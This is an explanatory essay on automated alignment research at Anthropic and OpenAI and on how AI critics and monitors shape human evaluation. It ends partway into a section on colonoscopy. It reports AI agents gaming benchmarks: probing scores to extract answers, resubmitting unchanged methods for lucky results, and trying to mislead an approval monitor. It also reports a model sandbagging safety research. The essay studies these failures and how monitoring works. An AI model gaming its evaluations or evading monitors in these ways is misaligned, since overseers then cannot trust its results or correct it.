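In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on AI agents doing the kind of research OpenAI had proposed automating in 2022. Anthropic gave its agents problems where software could score every attempt, so nobody had to review each idea. OpenAI's researchers gave agents parts of their daily work and steered them as they worked. Both companies still relied on people's judgment, but often at different points than in the 2022 plan.

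### A research problem that software can score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI more capable than people.

In the main version, the models picked the better of two chat answers. The teacher, a model with about half a billion parameters, labeled the training examples, some of them incorrectly. The student, about eight times as large, was trained on those labels. It might copy the teacher's mistakes or draw on its earlier training to do better.

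The researchers measured the result as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

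Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' method would have brought the student to 64.6% accuracy and Claude's method to 79.4%.

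The 0.97 may overstate how good the method is. In the experiment's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever scored well, even by luck. One extreme strategy was to train the same model from many random starting points, keep the one that happened to score best and build on it.

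The researchers then applied the best method to other tasks. Its PGR was 0.94 for checking math answers and 0.47 for checking code, which was still double the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's page says the trial used the agents' most effective method. The technical report calls it one of the best and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial may not have tested the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method poorly, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

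### Shortcuts that the researchers did not foresee

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also changed their predictions on the five test questions they were least sure about, one at a time, and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answers.

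None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could ask for a score helped only when the limit was about ten requests over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They were poor at foreseeing how their measure could fail, but they could recognize a failure once an agent had produced it. Nobody knows whether they recognized every failure. Testing on fresh data would not have caught every shortcut, because some shortcuts on math and code also worked on test questions from a different source or at a harder level. Someone had to examine the method and see that it did not use the teacher.

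Wen and colleagues say they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and it comes from people, including Leike, who were evaluating real alignment research. But it is an impression unsupported by timings, and a quick check can still miss an error.

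Anthropic warns that this may not last. Models' ideas could become much harder to verify, or be corrupted in ways that people struggle to notice, leading to what it calls an "alien science". The technical report already describes one of the agents' methods as alien. The method selects training examples partly by checking whether the student's internal representations place them near other examples with the same label. The researchers could follow this method, but they expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas they can't follow. They suggest training agents to be understandable. People would then have to judge how understandable an explanation is, and a clear explanation may still be wrong.

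Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge less well-defined work, such as scoping a research project. The researchers could calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) only because they had the correct labels. Nobody has such labels for project scoping, so people would need another way to decide whether a method that worked on chat answers also works for scoping.

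### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next step was to have agents correct models' bad behavior. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy with little human intervention. A broader study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts.

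For each failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a fixed way of scoring a model's behavior. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents knew the benchmarks but never saw the test cases, and they were not allowed to copy behavior from a more capable model. They also had to submit the trained model instead of a list of predictions. This made it much harder to extract answers one at a time, as agents had done in April.

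The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined scores from several benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, while another closes 60% on all three. The first has the higher ordinary average, 63% against 60%, but its geometric mean is 43%, so the second method scores higher.

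The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark completely hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, which is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behavior and not merely fitted the benchmarks. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

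The researchers deliberately chose held-back benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the others. They note that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because it was told to, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. The held-back benchmark for deception shows whether a fix for lying under pressure works in new situations, but it provides little evidence about lying on instruction.

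### The comparison with 28 researchers

In the study, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues say the comparison between people and agents isn't direct. Each person wrote a proposal without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and could learn from every result. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A researcher who could test their proposal once might have noticed the problem and fixed it.

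Reporting the best of 150 attempts also rewards luck. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score would then be about eight points too high on average.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The summary also says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller advantage.

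People's ideas also didn't help as starting points. In a new experiment, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which agents chose their own direction. In April, by contrast, agents had made much faster progress when each received a different, vague direction. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

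### Who checked for cheating

The agents produced 1,601 methods, more than people could have checked by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to explain its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that a person could later understand what it had done. AI monitors did the routine checks before a method could run. One looked for forbidden data in the code, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately.

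After each run, a monitor searched the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious transcript in full and decided whether the agent had cheated. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they had tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure.

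Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% is the rate it found in the work of its own copies, and the true rate could be higher. People could estimate how much the monitor missed by reading transcripts it had passed, but they would have to read a lot of them. If they read 100 and found no cheating, a rate of 3% among the rest would still be plausible, and would more than double the total rate of cheating.

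Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts in its written reasoning, but acknowledges that this may not hold for future models. People will therefore have to decide again with each new model whether to rely on the monitor, and they will need evidence that doesn't come from the monitor.

### The human judgments behind a benchmark

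Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because, in their study, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They cite the argument that flawed human judgment lets errors through on hard-to-supervise tasks. Benchmarks did decide whether each individual method worked, but people chose the benchmarks, checked them and decided how to combine the scores, and they could have made mistakes at any of these steps.

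| What people decided | Their choice | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures matter | Ten that researchers have studied widely and that a released model might plausibly show | Failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark |
| What counts as a failure | For deception, stating something the model knows is false when under pressure | Misleading someone by leaving out a fact |
| Whether a benchmark is sound | They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each | Uncommon errors, and errors that the readers share |
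| Which side effects to accept | They rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on three tests of general ability | Moderate losses on those tests, and any loss of other abilities |

The third row is the closest to ordinary evaluation, because a person reads examples and decides whether the official answers are right. The benchmarks had about 200 test cases on average. If ten of the official answers were wrong, someone who read 25 at random would see none of them about a quarter of the time. Reading more would solve that problem, but the reader would still miss any error they share, such as an official answer saying that antibiotics cure flu.

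The rule in the last row looks technical but leaves a lot open. With tests of this size, a method usually failed the check only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods passed even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. People still have to decide whether a more honest model is worth a loss of ten points.

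A language model also graded the answers on some benchmarks, and in the Petri tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged the results. A mistake that Sonnet 4.6 makes consistently would affect the scores in the same way as a mistake that human evaluators share.

In a later revision, the researchers retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "reliably" and limiting the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure. They also changed the sentence about fallible humans to say that fixes are evaluated by benchmarks or other tests chosen in advance, not by "open-ended human judgment". This is more accurate, since people still use their judgment, but earlier, when they choose the tests.

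Moving the judgment earlier lets people make it once for each benchmark, when they have time to consult experts, and publish the benchmark for others to criticize. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of papers does not have these opportunities. But a mistake in the benchmark affects every method that agents develop with it. The agents will also search for whatever scores well, so they are more likely to find the mistake than someone who uses the benchmark only to compare a few finished models.

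### Choosing what to measure

Choosing a measure takes different abilities from judging finished work. Suppose the pharmacist asks agents to improve the hospital's dosing program by minimizing the share of calculated doses that fall outside the recommended range. An agent could get a perfect score by making the program return no dose for any difficult case. She would reject this program at once if she saw it, but to choose a better measure she has to think of the problem before an agent exploits it, or be ready to find it afterward and try again.

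The researchers in the August study guarded against this trick by telling the agents that a model could not raise its score by refusing or hedging. They could write that rule because the trick is well known. The April experiment is a better test of foresight, and there the researchers' measures failed in ways none of them had expected. Both studies therefore support the modest assumption that people can improve a measure after seeing it fail, but not the stronger assumption that they can get it right the first time.

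Some failures appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff gave a model long tasks and observed kinds of misbehavior that its tests had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This worked because someone recognized the behavior as a failure while the model was still in limited internal use. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because agents cannot improve a score that nobody has defined.

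The choice of measure also affects how impressive a result looks. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

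Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, because the winning data had only about 2,400 examples. But the experiment measured only ten failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how well the model is aligned overall. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. The two percentages therefore don't show that most of the normal training was unnecessary, but a reader would need to know what the score leaves out to see that.

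### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses agents for research that mostly has no single score. *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports that by the company's own measurements it has built an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a member of the research staff.

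People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. To do this, they must recognize a good result, including in work they didn't do. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people make these judgments, and the plan relies on their competence, but OpenAI offers no evidence of how accurate those judgments are.

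Lack of time doesn't yet seem to be the main obstacle. At Leike's estimate of 12 hours of review for 1,000 hours of research, reviewing 3.1 agent workdays would take a researcher about 18 minutes a day. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent can do more in an hour than a person can, but it would have to be many times higher before people ran out of time to review the work.

OpenAI also found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may be the ones where human judgment matters most.

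This figure shows that agents still depend on people for longer tasks, but it is weaker evidence that people can check the work. A researcher might have stepped in because she noticed a mistake, the agent was stuck, or she had changed her mind about what she wanted. Where nobody stepped in, the work may have been fine, or nobody may have looked closely. OpenAI could learn more by planting errors in agents' work and counting how many its researchers catch.

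### Alerts that someone has to judge

Much of the checking at OpenAI now begins with an AI monitor. The company's July account describes a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who examines what the model did and can let it continue if the alarm was false. Debate and AI critics also leave adjudication to people, but here the user judges an action rather than a piece of research. She may easily see that a model has deleted a file but find it harder to tell whether the deletion was justified.

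OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and what they missed was minor. The test did not measure how often users correctly decide that an alarm is false.

OpenAI says it monitors all activity by Astra, one of its most capable models, including the model's written reasoning, and that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more staff could use it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, the process stops.

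This rule improves on Leike's 2022 proposal to discard work that people can't rigorously evaluate, which relied on reviewers to recognize such work. With a time limit, the process stops if a reviewer is still unsure after 30 minutes, so she doesn't have to admit that she is out of her depth. But the rule doesn't help if she is confident and wrong, or if the monitor never raises an alert. A short limit may also encourage staff to accept the first innocent explanation they find, especially if most alerts are false.

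### How the reviewer's job has changed since 2022

OpenAI's 2022 plan required a person with AI help to review each finished piece of research. In Anthropic's experiments, scoring replaces most of this review. Reviewing all 1,601 methods at 12 hours each would have taken over 19,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. With scores, people can concentrate on the few highest-scoring methods.

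Anthropic made this possible by choosing suitable problems. It says it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success for the April experiment, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people can review the conceptual research that Leike also hoped to automate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is about that kind of research.

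OpenAI's researchers are closer to the 2022 role, since they still judge results that have no score. But they also choose the task, watch the agent work and correct it, which gives them information that a reviewer of a finished paper would lack. They will lose some of this advantage if agents need less steering, because more of their supervision will then consist of judging finished work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

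*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, LessWrong, November 2026) similarly argues that AI developers should hand over to models the research in which success means raising a number, so that people have more time to design new measures and interpret surprising results. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. The post proposes a large public benchmark of safety research tasks to show which work researchers can safely delegate to which models.

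frmsaul also reports that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research, meaning that it deliberately did worse than it could. This would give reviewers a problem that the 2022 plan hardly considered. A sandbagged paper may contain no mistakes for a reviewer or an AI critic to find, only a weaker result than the model could have produced. A benchmark might expose this if the model scored far below others of similar general ability, but people would then have to decide whether it was holding back or was simply bad at the work.

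## How AI critics change what the evaluator must do

Staff who answer OpenAI's security alerts have to decide whether a machine was right to flag a problem. OpenAI's 2022 plan gave reviewers of research much the same task. Experiments with AI critics have measured how well people do this. In some, the AI finds flaws better than the people checking it, so it is unclear whether their judgment still improves the result.

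### Hidden flaws in short summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built the critic that OpenAI's plan credited with helping people find 50% more flaws. They gave paid labelers a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and asked them to list every flaw they could find in the summary. Labelers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt or edit, listed more flaws than those who worked alone.

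A longer list of criticisms may just contain more mistakes, so the researchers also had labelers write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw that they recorded. Other labelers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers of these summaries then judged whether each criticism was valid, approving 73% of those made alone and 71% of those made with the critic. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The critic therefore helped people find real flaws without making them much less careful, though they still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

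As in recursive reward modeling, this kind of help works only if the assistant's work is easier to judge than the original. Saunders and colleagues state this assumption, but their data give it mixed support. Labelers comparing criticisms agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy directly, but labelers would probably have agreed more about criticisms if those were much easier to judge. Saunders and colleagues also concede that a misleading criticism of a good summary may look just like a good criticism of a poor one.

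For some questions, there may be no easier task to give an assistant. For example, judging a plan to solve climate change raises hard economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about climate change.

### Flaws a model can detect but does not report

An evaluator can judge only the flaws that a critic describes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models report every flaw they can detect. They had a model write two summaries of the same passage, then chose between them in two ways. In one test, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model criticized each summary, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism.

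OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the model's own ratings picked better summaries than its critiques did, and that the gap did not shrink in larger models. The two methods should have worked about equally well if the model's critiques reported every flaw it could detect. According to the paper, the gap indicates that models can detect some problems that they can't or don't express.

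The evidence for a general gap is weaker. The researchers tested four artificial tasks with exact answers and found a gap in the same direction for a logic puzzle, but in the opposite direction for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text. They also suggest a less worrying explanation for the result on summaries. Labelers have recognizable writing styles, so the model may have learned whose summaries tend to be poor and marked those summaries down without detecting any particular flaw.

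When a critic estimates that a program probably contains an error but can't identify it, the evaluator faces a different problem from a false criticism. Suppose a critic gives the hospital's dosing program a 90% chance of containing a serious error but can't name one. The pharmacist has no specific claim to check. She can search the program herself, which is the work she needed help with, or reject it based on the critic's estimate alone.

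### People, critics and teams reviewing code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critics on harder work, code written by ChatGPT. They asked contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code, choosing ones that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. The researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT on these examples, then compared its reviews with those of contractors who had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments.

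CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more trivial and nonexistent problems. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They made fewer false reports than CriticGPT, but more than contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was filtering.

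This is encouraging evidence that programmers can judge a critic's claims, but the task was easier to score than it would be in practice. The contractors who rated the reviews could see a description of the known bug, and they agreed with each other less without one. McAleese and colleagues give this as one reason for planting bugs, since contractors may struggle to check a critic's more obscure claims. The contractors who wrote reviews sometimes did not know a particular software library. The programs were also short, and the researchers did not study bugs that spread across many lines, which may be harder for a critic to explain and for a person to confirm.

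McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters lowered the ratings of answers rated flawless by that much only 6% of the time. The difference is partly because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized, and some raters may have accepted false criticisms. Still, the result suggests that critics can find flaws in work that people have already approved.

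The models in both experiments are far weaker than today's, so their detection rates are mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms remains. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more problems or fewer, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more false ones. They did not know which balance would produce the best training data. That depends partly on how well the person reading the list can tell real bugs from false ones.

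### One hundred answers and two critics

The best use of a human evaluator changes as the AI critic improves, as an invented example shows. An evaluator judges 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. Working alone, she accepts 10 of the flawed answers and rejects eight sound ones, making 18 errors.

She then gets a critic that objects to 18 of the flawed answers and 24 of the sound ones. She reads each objection, accepts 80% of the valid ones and 25% of the false ones, and rejects an answer whenever she accepts an objection to it. A later critic objects to 19 flawed answers and only two sound ones. For simplicity, the table counts every flaw the critic misses as uncaught, though in practice she might notice a few herself.

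| How she decides | Flaws missed | Sound answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First critic, accepting every objection | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| First critic, judging each objection | 5.6 | 6 | 11.6 |
| Better critic, accepting every objection | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Better critic, judging each objection | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 |

With the first critic, the evaluator needs to judge each objection herself. Accepting them all would leave her worse off than having no critic, while judging them cuts her errors by about a third. With the better critic, judging the objections does more harm than good, because on average she dismisses 3.8 valid objections along with 1.5 false ones.

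The evaluator's task was first to find flaws herself, and then to judge the flaws an AI critic reported. Once the critic is good enough, she has to decide whether to defer to it. She can make that decision badly even if she judges flaws as well as before.

### When deferring reduces errors

Let v be the number of valid objections and f the number of false ones. If the evaluator accepts everything, she avoids dismissing 20% of the valid objections but loses the chance to dismiss 75% of the false ones. Deferring therefore reduces her errors when

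0.20v > 0.75f, or v > 3.75f.

For the less skilled evaluator, deferring to the critic works at least as well as judging each objection if at least 79% of the objections are valid. The share is 43% for the first critic and 90% for the better one. A more skilled evaluator, who accepted 90% of valid objections and only 10% of false ones, would make 3.1 errors by judging the better critic's objections herself, slightly more than the three she would make by deferring.

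The rule changes if some errors matter more than others. Suppose missing a flaw is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound answer. With the first critic, judging each objection then results in 62 penalty points, while accepting them all results in 44. A hospital might sensibly reject every dosing program that draws an objection, even though most of the objections are false, provided it can get another program.

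Whether the evaluator should defer to the critic also depends on the quality of the answers. Suppose the model improves until only two answers in 100 are flawed. The better critic still catches 95% of flaws and objects to 2.5% of sound answers, but most of its objections are now false because there are so few flaws to find. The evaluator would make about 1.1 errors per 100 answers by judging each objection and about 2.6 by deferring. Deferring can therefore be correct for one model but wrong for its successor, even if the critic hasn't changed.

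To apply the rule, the evaluator needs to know how often the critic is right. She can't learn this from her own verdicts on its objections, because if she wrongly dismisses a valid objection, she will count it as the critic's mistake. Someone has to establish the right answers another way, for example by planting errors, running software checks or paying experts to spend much longer checking.

Establishing whether the evaluator should defer to the better critic takes a lot of checking. If experts check 20 of its objections and find 18 valid, the true share of valid objections could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and some of those rates are too low to justify deferring. With 180 valid objections out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. Checking objections doesn't reveal the flaws the critic missed, so experts would also have to read many of the answers it passed.

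In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of research papers on whether they are correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The study uses this design because two AI reviewers with similar overall scores can fail differently. One may exaggerate minor problems while the other misses serious ones. An evaluator would have good reason to filter the first reviewer's objections, but filtering would not reveal the problems the second reviewer missed.

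*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at the AAAI-26 conference on AI. The organizers had a second model look for problems in the reviews, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The second model did not have access to the papers, so it could spot some badly written reviews but could not check a criticism against the paper. People who read only the flagged reviews relied on this model to find the bad ones.

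### Letting the AI's confidence choose what people see

Google DeepMind, whose safety plan calls for amplified oversight, has tested a way to defer to AI only some of the time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The study treated higher-quality human ratings as the correct labels. The AI searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with it.

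The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used the human vote on these sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

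The study then tested different kinds of help for raters on these harder sentences. Individual raters working alone were right about 69% of the time. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. Showing them only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

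When several raters saw the evidence and then voted on each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. This is good evidence that people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, if they work on the right cases and don't see its conclusion first.

The combined system's accuracy depends heavily on the AI's confidence. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, which is roughly three-quarters of the system's remaining errors. Better raters could not have corrected these errors, because the AI was confident about those sentences and so no person checked them.

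People who rely on the same AI help may also make more similar judgments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show what caused the difference, but the 2026 paper suggests that the critique may have anchored their judgments. If so, the closer agreement would make the ratings look more reliable than they are, and a majority vote would correct fewer errors.

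Allowing a critic to approve an answer is another way to reduce false objections. For their study of which flaws models report, Saunders and colleagues made the model write a criticism even when a summary was perfect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer, which makes it more like a verifier than an opponent. The evaluator would have fewer false objections to reject, but she would have to decide how much to trust the critic's approval.

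### Critics that miss what the generator misses

A critic's approval is least informative when the critic misses the same kinds of errors as the system that produced the work. This is a reasonable concern because developers often build both from the same model. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in its study started from the same model, and Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries and criticize them.

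Saunders and colleagues showed that a model can find flaws in its own work. Larger models wrote summaries that labelers found harder to criticize, but they were also better at criticizing their own summaries, and this ability to self-criticize improved faster. The researchers caution that the trend may not be fundamental and might disappear if developers trained both abilities with reinforcement learning.

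The tests are less informative about flaws that both systems miss. McAleese and colleagues used bugs that people had planted and bugs in ChatGPT's code that a person had already caught, so neither set could include a natural error that no person had noticed. The check on answers rated flawless did include such errors, but only those that CriticGPT flagged.

Suppose the better critic catches 19 of 20 flaws that people plant but 12 of 20 that the generator makes. A developer who measured the critic on planted flaws would expect deferring to it to produce three errors per 100 answers, but it would produce ten. The developer then trains the generator until the critic no longer finds those 12 flaws. Objections become rare, and the developer may believe the answers are nearly perfect, although the other eight flaws remain.

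An evaluator who reads the answers herself helps only if her blind spots differ from the critic's. If she catches half of the eight flaws the critic misses, which is her usual rate, she finds four, but she also rejects about eight sound answers that the critic passed. The extra check is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is at least about twice as bad as rejecting a sound answer. If she shares the critic's blind spot, she finds none of the eight flaws and still rejects about eight sound answers.

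Jain and colleagues found that people and AI make partly different mistakes, since human accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure. They argue that a system trained to exploit one kind of evaluator's weaknesses would have more trouble fooling both. Critics can also create new shared errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic may remove some human biases from training data while introducing consistent biases of its own, which could make the trained model worse.

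### Whether evaluators keep their skills

A developer who defers to an AI critic still needs people who can find flaws without it, because their work shows whether the critic can be trusted. But evaluators who use the critic every day will get little practice at this, and if they lose the skill, the developer will have no way to check the critic.

Evaluators' ability to judge objections may weaken too. Suppose that after years of using critics, the hypothetical evaluator accepts 60% of valid objections and 40% of false ones. With the first critic, she would make 18.8 errors, slightly more than she used to make without help.

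Plans that rely on people to keep checking AI systems need those people to keep their skills. UK AISI's safety case, for example, relies on human judgments for retraining as long as the agent is in use. Leike, in a 2023 talk, treated human ability as roughly constant, and so do McAleese and colleagues, who write that AI critics will keep getting more intelligent and people will not. Neither accounts for the possibility that using the critics could make people's skills decline.

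In its 2022 summary of the first critic experiment, OpenAI says it eventually wants assistants that people can trust with all the mental work of evaluation, so that people can concentrate on communicating their preferences. The summary doesn't discuss how people would keep the skills to judge whether the assistants deserve that trust.

According to DevClass (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program ran a more recent trial partly out of concern that supervising increasingly capable AI becomes harder if people's own abilities are weaker. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes how the researchers randomly divided 52 mostly junior software engineers into two groups and asked them to write code with a library that none of them knew. One group could use an AI assistant that could write all of the code. Both groups then took a quiz.

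The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67% (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell when code is wrong and why. An evaluator needs the same ability to judge a critic's bug report. The engineers without AI ran into more errors while coding, and the researchers suggest that these engineers learned by fixing them.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Engineers who had it write or debug most of their code averaged under 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or only asked about concepts averaged 65% or more. These groups had two to seven members each. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations or about concepts.

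The trial quizzed participants right after the task, so the researchers don't know whether the difference lasts. Because the quiz measured how well people learned a new skill, the result matters for evaluators in training but does not show that experienced evaluators forget what they know.

Other studies of AI help have found mixed effects on unaided skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been slower to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds effects ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. Its leading explanation is that the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking,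 but it says no study has established this.

Practice can also improve unaided judgment. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, now more experienced, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the evidence no longer helped them, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers may therefore need to adjust the help they give as evaluators' skills change.

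### Two studies of doctors

The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides whether each one is real, much as an evaluator decides whether each of a critic's objections is valid.

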